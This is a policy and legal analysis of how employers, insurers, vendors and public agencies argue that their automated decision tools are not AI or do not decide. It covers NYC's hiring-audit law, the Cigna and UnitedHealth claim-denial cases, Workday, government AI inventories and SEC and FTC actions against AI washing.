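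Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion. They suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however it works and whatever role the employer says it plays. All three versions of the résumé tool would then need an audit, including Version A with its handwritten points table. The present rule may encourage employers to rely less on scores. The proposal would weaken that incentive, as Wright and colleagues partly concede, because an employer that barely looks at the score would need the same audit as one that follows it blindly.

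### The count a year later

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten firms. An industry report had found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software.

The gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure evasion. Applicant-tracking software often ranks or filters applicants, but some of it only stores their files, and some of these companies may hire few people in New York City.

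The city keeps no central register, so the collection is probably incomplete. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The team left out one report because it disappeared before they could verify its data.

### The impact ratio, and why published ratios look good

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted long before Local Law 144, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

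The 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 ratios, of which nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. (This doesn't match the paper's statement elsewhere that 96% were above the threshold.) But auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

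The most likely explanation is that employers published audits selectively. Wright and colleagues give one possible example, an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

Some employers did publish poor ratios, though. Fleischer-Black compared the first five audits he found:

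| Employer | Applications | Lowest ratio reported |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, from several employers | 0.82 |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 |

The Hartford's audit rightly warned that ratios from such small groups "may be volatile or meaningless". If half of the group with the highest selection rate advances, a group of six in which two advance has a ratio of 0.67, and a third success would raise it to 1. NBCUniversal's figure has the opposite weakness, because the rule lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, and the total can hide a bad result at one company.

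The way an audit handles data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports in the Cornell study omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule after accounting for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In the example above, suppose 20 more applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women the tool rejected. The women's true rate would be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

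For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median. This can miss disparities at the top of the list, where recruiters look. Suppose 250 men and 250 women apply, and 130 men and 120 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the recruiter reads about only the 30 highest scorers, and they are 20 men and 10 women, the ratio for that group is 0.5. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process.

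### The fine against the lawsuit

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for skipping the audit at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. The total could be higher, because the law doesn't specify whether violations count per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Lawyers may therefore advise that it is safer not to publish. The paper argues that such cases can cost much more than the city's fines, but the one it cites settled for $365,000, which is less than a full year of maximum fines.

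The argument still works because the chance of a fine has been so small. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying the yearly maximum, its expected loss from silence is about $5,500. If publishing a poor ratio adds two percentage points to the chance of a $365,000 settlement, the expected loss from publishing is $7,300, before legal fees and bad press. With a 5% chance of the maximum fine, silence would cost about $27,000 and publishing would be much cheaper.

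State law adds to the risk of publishing an audit. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes how New York State later amended its human rights law on practices with a discriminatory effect. An employer's defence now involves showing that the practice serves a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

Employers avoid more of this risk by deciding that the law doesn't cover them than by withholding an audit. An employer that has decided it isn't covered doesn't need to commission an audit, so there is no poor ratio that a court could order it to hand over. Nervous employers would get little reassurance from a good ratio either, because a figure above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that they will win a lawsuit.

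### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the department's enforcement ineffective after reviewing its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had relied mainly on complaints, but these rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public phone line, 75% of the calls were sent to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

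Even a well-informed applicant would struggle to complain. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, according to the consultancy Buck, but an employer's published audit need not name it. If an employer has classified its tool as outside the law, applicants may get no notice that the tool exists. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department had not received many complaints, but this was poor evidence that employers were complying. She also testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

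The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Timko and Schmidt, who report these figures, work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and prepared two of the five in the table above. They therefore benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

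The department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore excluded the hundreds of employers that posted nothing. The figures show how poorly the city checked employers that had published audits, but the 17 potential violations don't measure how often employers labelled their tools as outside the law.

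According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the department had arranged for expert help from the city's technology office but did not consistently use it when deciding whether a tool was an AEDT. An employer that wrongly claimed the law did not cover its tool therefore had little reason to expect a technical challenge.

### What the city has done since

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and interviews and product demonstrations where appropriate.

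The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The refusal to look beyond complaints matters most here, because the department is unlikely to notice employers that publish nothing unless it looks for them. It cited a lack of resources. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement.

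The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, and a larger budget. In May, Levine told the council that the department had 409 staff and authority for 561, its highest ever (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a car dealer, but did not mention Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that he stressed enforcing existing laws in his strategy on AI. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

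The definition has not changed. In late August 2026, DCWP still offered the 2023 rule and its original FAQ as current guidance. The department's October 2026 AI proposal concerns customer-service chatbots (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which may eventually produce better data. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144.

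### Judging an employer's reasons

None of the three studies can show why a particular employer published nothing. White's account comes closest to showing a motive, because his clients began preparing audits and stopped when the rule changed, which suggests they had expected the law to cover them. But a firm that finds the narrower rule doesn't cover it has done nothing wrong, unless it misdescribed how it used the tool. The clients who withheld finished audits are easier to judge, because they knew the results and, by the auditors' account, the law covered their tools. They failed to publish, though, without ever claiming to be exempt.

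To show that an employer labelled a tool out dishonestly, an inspector would have to establish that the output decided who advanced and that the employer knew it. The most useful records would be:

- the tool's settings, including cut-off scores, the default sort order and any "knockout" questions that reject applicants automatically
- logs of which applications a person opened, and when, matched with each applicant's score and result
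- the written weights and instructions that recruiters received, with the dates of any changes, especially around April 2023
- contracts and correspondence with vendors and auditors, including draft and unpublished audits
- for an employer that says it switched the tool off in New York City, the dates and the jobs affected

Some audit findings and logs may be hard to get. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Vendors hold many of the logs, but Local Law 144 places its duties on employers.

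The logs are worth the effort of checking because they show whether anyone read the low-scoring applications. If recruiters opened files throughout the list and interviewed several low scorers, the employer is probably right that the law doesn't apply.

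## When insurers, vendors and public agencies say a tool is not AI or does not decide

Insurers, software vendors and public agencies defend their tools much as New York's employers did, by saying that a tool is not AI, or that it only advises and a person decides. Such a denial may be false and contradicted by the organisation's own records. It may be true under a narrow definition, even though the tool does what its critics object to. The two sides may also agree on what the software does but honestly disagree about what counts as AI or as a decision.

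### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is software that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check claims for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. It compares the code for the procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. On its website, Cigna calls PxDx "simple sorting technology" that "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning". It says it pays 94% of the claims automatically and that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

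However, internal records obtained by ProPublica show that over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in ten seconds. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews the cases. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but gave no details. The 94% figure doesn't support that response, because it counts approvals and the dispute is about how doctors handle the remaining claims.

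Cigna's statement that PxDx is not AI is probably true under the narrower definitions. Muney's team wrote the list of approved matches, so PxDx resembles Version A of the résumé tool, the handwritten points table. The European Commission's guidelines and the White House budget office's notes exclude software that follows only human-written rules.

The statement about algorithms is false in the ordinary sense of "algorithm", since matching codes against a list is a step-by-step procedure. Cigna (2025) nevertheless repeated it in a court document, where it also admitted using PxDx to determine whether services are medically necessary. The claim that doctors review the mismatches matters most to patients, and the records contradict it most directly.

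Six patients sued Cigna in California, and the court accepted Cigna's defence that PxDx was not used on the claims of three of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes evidence from a Cigna medical officer that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these three patients had received none. They offered no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers have made this defence in several cases and that patients can find it hard to disprove.

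The judge let other claims proceed because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He rejected the idea that a doctor who merely "pushes the button" makes the decision, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that two plaintiffs remained in August 2026. They were still taking depositions, and the court had not yet decided whether they could represent other patients.

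### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long he or she will need to stay in a nursing facility. Its maker, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. It manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the federal health insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that runs naviHealth, told Twin Cities Business that the tool is "not used to make coverage determinations" (*UnitedHealth Group Used AI to Deny Coverage, Lawsuit Alleges*). Optum has also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). That is probably true, but software that learns to make predictions from past cases can be AI without generating text.

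Insurers have a strong legal reason to say that people make their coverage decisions. Medicare guidance quoted by Blumenthal (2025), a senator investigating the industry, allows an algorithm to assist with a decision, but a decision based on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history and doctor's advice breaks the rules. If UnitedHealth admitted that nH Predict made coverage decisions, it would come close to admitting a violation.

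UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest denial that nH Predict decides coverage in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who never rely on nH Predict to deny coverage. The company concedes that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay.

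That concession matters because coverage can end at a review. If a coordinator schedules a review for day 15 instead of day 25 because the tool predicts a short stay, the patient could lose coverage ten days sooner, even if the doctor judges the file independently.

In October 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published internal documents that are harder to reconcile with the denial. According to notes in a 2022 presentation, the coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, replied that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

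Another document listed a predicted stay of 16.6 days for a patient whose lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The figures match closely, but the patient entered the facility on 3 June 2019, before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare on 1 July. The match may show how naviHealth used the tool for another insurer.

The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare initially denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed the requests. The timing is suspicious, but the company changed both the software and who handled the requests.

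Minutes from 2021 are better evidence that advice can change outcomes. In a test of a different UnitedHealthcare tool, reviews became faster and denials increased, although clinicians still made each denial. According to the minutes, denials increased because of evidence the original reviewers had missed, so the extra denials may have been correct.

Critics often cite appeals. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in July that UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients or providers appealed. This suggests that many initial denials were wrong, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict, because the requests dated from June 2024 and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. UnitedHealthcare also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where it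 says it doesn't use nH Predict.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), allege that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from the tool's recommendations. According to Healthcare Dive, the news site STAT had earlier reported that the company pressed staff to follow the tool. If the patients prove their allegation, UnitedHealth's claim that the tool does not decide is false in substance, even if a doctor signed every decision. The allegation has not yet been proved or disproved.

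The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. In *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. She ordered the company to produce documents on the tool's design, the company's AI review board, and how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the relevant staff. Georgetown Law's list shows no ruling on the merits as of its latest filing, dated 18 September 2026.

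### Workday and the question of who rejects an applicant

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argues that its customers set the criteria and make the hiring decisions, and that its tools only compare an application with what the employer asked for.

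In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the case go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A recruiter probably did not read that application, but a simple knockout question chosen by the employer, such as whether the applicant holds a required licence, would reject someone just as quickly.

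In May 2025 the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate or who made the decisions.

Much of this is a good-faith disagreement about what "decide" means. An employer may turn on a feature that rejects low-scoring applicants, but Workday designs how the feature scores them, so each controls part of the result. Workday's position is weaker where it has marketed the software as rejecting applicants itself. Mobley's complaint quotes a Workday web page that advertised automatically moving candidates forward or "dispositioning" them, recruiters' jargon for closing an application.

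### California agencies that reported nothing

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. The news organization CalMatters revealed in 2025 that the department had surveyed nearly 200 agencies and none had reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters compared that answer with tools it knew about. The state prison system scores inmates on their risk of reoffending. The unemployment agency had used fraud-scoring software that led it to pause payments on 1.1 million claims at the end of 2020. The legislature's analysts later estimated that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. Because the survey covered current and planned systems, this older example doesn't prove that the agency answered wrongly.

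The risk scores are harder to explain. The law covers statistical models as well as AI, and includes tools that merely "assist" a person's decision in fields such as criminal justice. An agency therefore can't truthfully answer "none" just because an official makes the final decision. At least some of the answers were probably false under the law's definition. There is no public evidence that officials meant to mislead, and they may have assumed that "high-risk" referred to newer or fully automatic systems. The department relied on the agencies' answers.

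### New York City's inventory

New York City also depends on what its agencies report. In 2026 the State Comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of how the city governs its own use of AI, which is separate from the audit of its hiring law. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. The city still had no complete inventory of AI tools, and agencies could treat risk assessments as voluntary.

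The city replied that its March report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be using more tools, reporting more of them, or both. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, is supposed to analyse agencies' tools and handle public complaints. By late summer, City Hall had announced little about the office beyond a budget for six positions.

The audit showed that nobody could check an agency's denial, though it did not find a false one. The public therefore faces the same uncertainty as with null compliance under the hiring law.

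### Federal inventories and the "principal basis" test

Federal agencies must say in their yearly inventories which of their AI uses are high-impact. Under the budget office's 2025 memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. In the 2024 inventories, which used a similar earlier test, agencies initially reported more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 as affecting rights or safety.

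The word "principal" lets agencies argue that a tool only advises. Suppose a benefits office uses a score to choose which claims to investigate, and an investigator then reads the whole file before refusing payment. The score is probably not a principal basis for the refusal. But if the office stops payments during the investigation, the score is the main reason the claimant goes without money in the meantime. An agency that looks only at the final decision could call the tool low-impact in good faith, and a claimant could reasonably disagree.

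A federal agency that wants to treat a presumed high-impact use, such as hiring, differently must record its reasons. That makes a federal denial easier to audit than California's answer of "none", as long as the agency listed the tool.

### Checks that separate the three kinds of denial

If staff rarely depart from a tool's output, the tool may in effect be deciding, or staff may agree with it because it is usually right. Suppose reviewers end coverage on the predicted date in 97 of 100 cases. An auditor could give the same files to other doctors without the prediction. If they choose the predicted date in 95 cases, the tool is probably just accurate. If they choose it in only 70, the prediction is steering the reviewers, and the claim that the tool only advises is false in practice. Targets and disciplinary records help to explain such a gap, so the material on staff incentives ordered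 in the Minnesota case may prove more useful than the source code, which the judge did not require.

Software logs are the best source for how long a reviewer spent on each case, but staffing numbers can set an upper limit without them. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to records ProPublica saw. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had at most 9.5 seconds per claim on average. A short review can still be correct, since a missing code takes seconds to spot, but it contradicts a claim that a doctor weighed the patient's history.

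**Contract and procurement terms.** An insurer's plan documents show what it promised patients, and both the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases rest partly on such promises. A vendor contract may show whether staff can override the output, whether the buyer can see the logs and whether the vendor's fee depends on savings. An auditor can also compare a public agency's purchase records with the inventory. If an agency has a contract for risk-scoring software but reported no such tool, it should explain why, although it may have bought the software and never switched it on.

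A vendor's sales material that promises automatic rejections or fewer denials overturned on appeal is hard to reconcile with a later statement that the tool is only a guide. Marketing can exaggerate, though, so an auditor should check whether the customer switched the advertised feature on. If the parties agree on the settings, logs and contracts but still dispute whether the tool "decides", they disagree about the law's wording, and a court or regulator has to settle it.

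## Checking a claim that a product uses AI

Unlike Cigna, some companies advertise AI that barely works or does not exist. US authorities treat this practice, called AI washing, as ordinary deception or securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) what they tell customers. Both ask whether a statement was true and whether it was material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. They seldom need a statutory definition of AI, because they compare the product with the company's own claim about it.

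The approach is older than the AI boom. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the SEC's AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, compares them with the SEC's case against Theranos. Theranos told investors that its own device could run a broad range of blood tests, but it processed most samples on modified commercial machines. The SEC's former leadership called one AI case, against the founder of the hiring start-up Joonko, "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

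### Claims to investors

The first two AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were simple. The investment adviser Delphia said its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia lacked the capabilities it claimed and that Global Predictions had made false claims about its use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

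Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, is a more useful case for a checker because its product did contain AI. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit it deployed before September 2022 ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own version and said in share registration documents that the product eliminated human order taking. But the software turned speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker to enter about 70% of orders.

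Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. Suppose a restaurant takes 100 orders with the later version, its staff step in on five, and the workers abroad enter 70. Presto's measure gives 95%, but the software finished at most 30 orders alone, and the original version would have finished none.

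To show that this mattered to investors, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had thought the rate covered all human intervention and would have considered the truth material in rating the shares. The provision the SEC used requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone. Presto paid no penalty, which the SEC attributed to the company's cooperation and corrections. The SEC also mentioned Presto's poor finances in the order.

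A much more serious case involves the shopping app Nate, whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed users' purchases on retail websites. In February 2020, a prospective investor asked how often a person had to intervene. Saniger replied that, for "the automation piece only", success ranged from 93% to 97%. The SEC (2025) alleges in its complaint that workers were then completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, when the second funding round closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

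Nate did start using automated "bots" that autumn, and a definition of AI might have mattered for them. The SEC calls the bots much less advanced than the AI Saniger had described. It also says they worked only on websites they had been "specifically trained on", and some software of that kind could meet the OECD's broad definition. But the investors had paid before the bots existed, and Saniger could hardly argue that bots were what he had promised, because he had dismissed bots in his own pitch materials as software that crashed whenever a shop changed its site.

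Prosecutors have also charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how broadly these legal theories apply. There appears to be no verdict as of early December 2026.

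The SEC alleged that the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology firm, invented results for software marketed as using AI to detect advertising fraud. He pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and went to prison on a sentence of a year and a day, although prosecutors described the scheme as accounting fraud.

The SEC has no rule defining "AI" for company filings. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee made a nonbinding recommendation that companies define the term themselves, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. If companies did so, a checker could compare a product with the company's stated definition. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, but named no companies.

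### Claims to customers

The FTC's cases are more mixed, because some of the companies had real AI products but made false or unsupported claims about them. The FTC announced a group of these cases in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply, and it has continued to bring them under the Trump administration.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox Media Group and two partners | AI targeted advertisements using conversations overheard by smart devices | They used no voice data and resold email lists | $930,000 in total |
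| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It never tested whether the chatbot matched a lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition was free of gender and racial bias | The claim was false, misleading or unsupported | Settlement order |
| Workado | Its tool was accurate | It lacked support for its accuracy claims | Must have reliable evidence for such claims |
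| Air AI | Buyers would earn more and could get refunds | It exaggerated earnings and failed to honour refunds | $18 million judgment, of which it pays $50,000 |

Only the Cox case clearly fits the strict meaning of AI washing. The FTC alleged that Cox's "Active Listening" service did not listen to consumers at all, and pointed out that a working version would also have been illegal because consumers had not properly consented. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August.

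The FTC can sometimes challenge a claim without showing that it is false. According to its announcement of the DoNotPay case, part of the charge was that the company had done no testing to support its comparison with lawyers. An outside checker can likewise ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies to keep records of such evidence from the start and to separate what a product does now from what they hope it will do.

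The two best counts of these cases differ. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 since 2024, including Cox, while Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. They probably differ because lawyers apply "AI washing" to different things, including get-rich-quick schemes that merely mention AI. In one such case, Ascend Ecom, the FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million on online shops that were supposed to earn them a steady income with the help of AI.

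DLA Piper also found that seven of the last eight cases concerned claims made to other businesses. An employer that buys a résumé ranker because of a false AI claim is therefore the kind of customer the FTC has been protecting. Firms that write the sales material can also be liable. Cox's two partners each paid $25,000 over charges that included giving Cox misleading pitches and answers to customers' questions.

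In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The agency had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, voted against the case when he was a commissioner. Rytr's product did use AI, so the reversal does not protect a company that lies about using it.

The sums are small compared with what a false claim can bring in. When the FTC relies on the FTC Act alone, it must usually win an administrative case and then sue in federal court before it can get money for customers, so it has reason to settle for less. An order raises the penalty for a repeat offence to as much as $53,088 per violation. The risk of prison is probably a stronger deterrent than these penalties for a founder who raises tens of millions from investors.

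European law also relies on general rules. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, whatever technology the product uses. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

### How common false claims are

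Enforcement cases can't show how common false AI claims are, because agencies choose a few targets and look hardest where someone has lost money. The best-known measurement, now old, comes from *The State of AI* (2019), for which the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries. In about 40% of cases, it found no evidence that AI was material to what the company offered.

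MMC's survey is decent evidence that the AI label was used loosely in 2019, but it doesn't measure how many companies lied, so the often-repeated claim that "40% of AI start-ups are fake" goes too far. Outside databases and analysts had labeled many of the companies as AI, and some of those companies may never have claimed the label. MMC could also have missed AI that a company didn't describe publicly. Its test was stricter than most legal definitions: a lender using an ordinary logistic regression might fail it and still have an AI system under the OECD's definition. The survey is also weak evidence about 2026, when almost any company can add a language model to its product in an afternoon.

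The same survey found that start-ups with the AI label attracted 15% to 50% more money in their funding rounds than other technology companies, which gives companies a motive to use the label. Some of that difference may exist because the labelled companies were better, since the survey did not assign labels at random.

Researchers could compare companies' AI statements with their patents or job advertisements, but both are imperfect substitutes for examining the product. Version C of the résumé tool, which sends applications to another company's language model, needs no patent and perhaps no machine learning staff. It would look like AI washing on either measure, even though it uses AI.

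### What the word does to buyers

Investors may like the label more than customers do. In *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions that either mentioned AI or did not. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, apparently because they felt less trust, and the effect was larger for products that seemed risky. The purchases were hypothetical, so the effect on real sales could be smaller. Attitudes may also have changed as more people have started using AI.

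Langer and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, varied the technical term used for automated decision systems in two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. The term alone changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The researchers point out that organisations could choose terms strategically.

A vendor of hiring software therefore has some reason to call its product "AI" to investors and use a plainer term, such as "scoring tool", with applicants. Neither experiment tested employers, who buy the software.

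### One product with two descriptions

A vendor that calls a product AI in one place and not in another is not always being dishonest, because the texts that define AI differ. Version B, the logistic regression, is AI under the OECD's explanation of its definition, so its vendor can defend calling it "AI-powered" in an American brochure. The same vendor could tell a European authority that B is outside the AI Act, relying on the banks' reading of the Commission's guidelines.

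Advertising Version A, the handwritten points table, as AI is harder to excuse. If the vendor then tells the authority that people wrote every rule, the advertisement was misleading. It does not make A an AI system, because the definition in Article 3(1) depends on how the software works, though marketing counts for more when an authority decides what a system is for. But the advertisement gives the authority a good reason to ask for the development records, and the vendor's defence under the AI Act would be useful evidence for a customer who wants a refund.

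It is hard to find a documented case of a company advertising that a product uses AI and formally telling a regulator that the same product does not. Workday comes fairly close, because its marketing is hard to reconcile with its defence in court, but that dispute is about who makes the decisions, not whether the product uses AI.

Presto's internal messages show how a company can come to describe its product differently to customers and investors. In October 2022 a senior executive wrote that staff should not mention an "automation rate" to customers, because the term implied there was no supervision, "which isn't true". Three months later, Presto was still giving investors "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99%. A checker should therefore compare how the sales pitch, the investor presentation and any regulatory filing describe the same feature.

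### What to ask the company for

A check starts with the exact claim, since "uses AI", "uses our own AI" and "works without people" need different evidence. The next step is to ask for the model's name and version, who built it, and what part of the product stops working without it. The vendor of Version C could truthfully say that its tool uses AI. If it said "our proprietary AI", it would repeat Presto's first mistake, and its contract with the language model's supplier would show that.

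The next request is for the training data. B's vendor can produce several thousand past applications and the weights fitted to them, while A's vendor can produce only the minutes of a meeting with recruiters. C's vendor has no training data of its own, which is acceptable, but it should be able to explain how it tested the model on résumés.

Presto and, allegedly, Nate misreported the share of cases handled without people. A checker should ask for the raw logs and count everyone who touches a case, including contractors and the supplier's staff. Many real AI products use people to label data and review difficult cases, so human help does not make a claim false unless the company said people didn't do this work.

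Error rates need the same care, because human work can hide the software's mistakes. Take an invented ordering system:

| Who completed the order | Orders | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers | 700 | 14 | 98% |
| Software alone | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 | 95.6% |

The company could advertise 95.6% accuracy, which would be correct for the service as a whole. The software's own accuracy is 90%, and even that may overstate its ability if the system passes the hardest orders to people.

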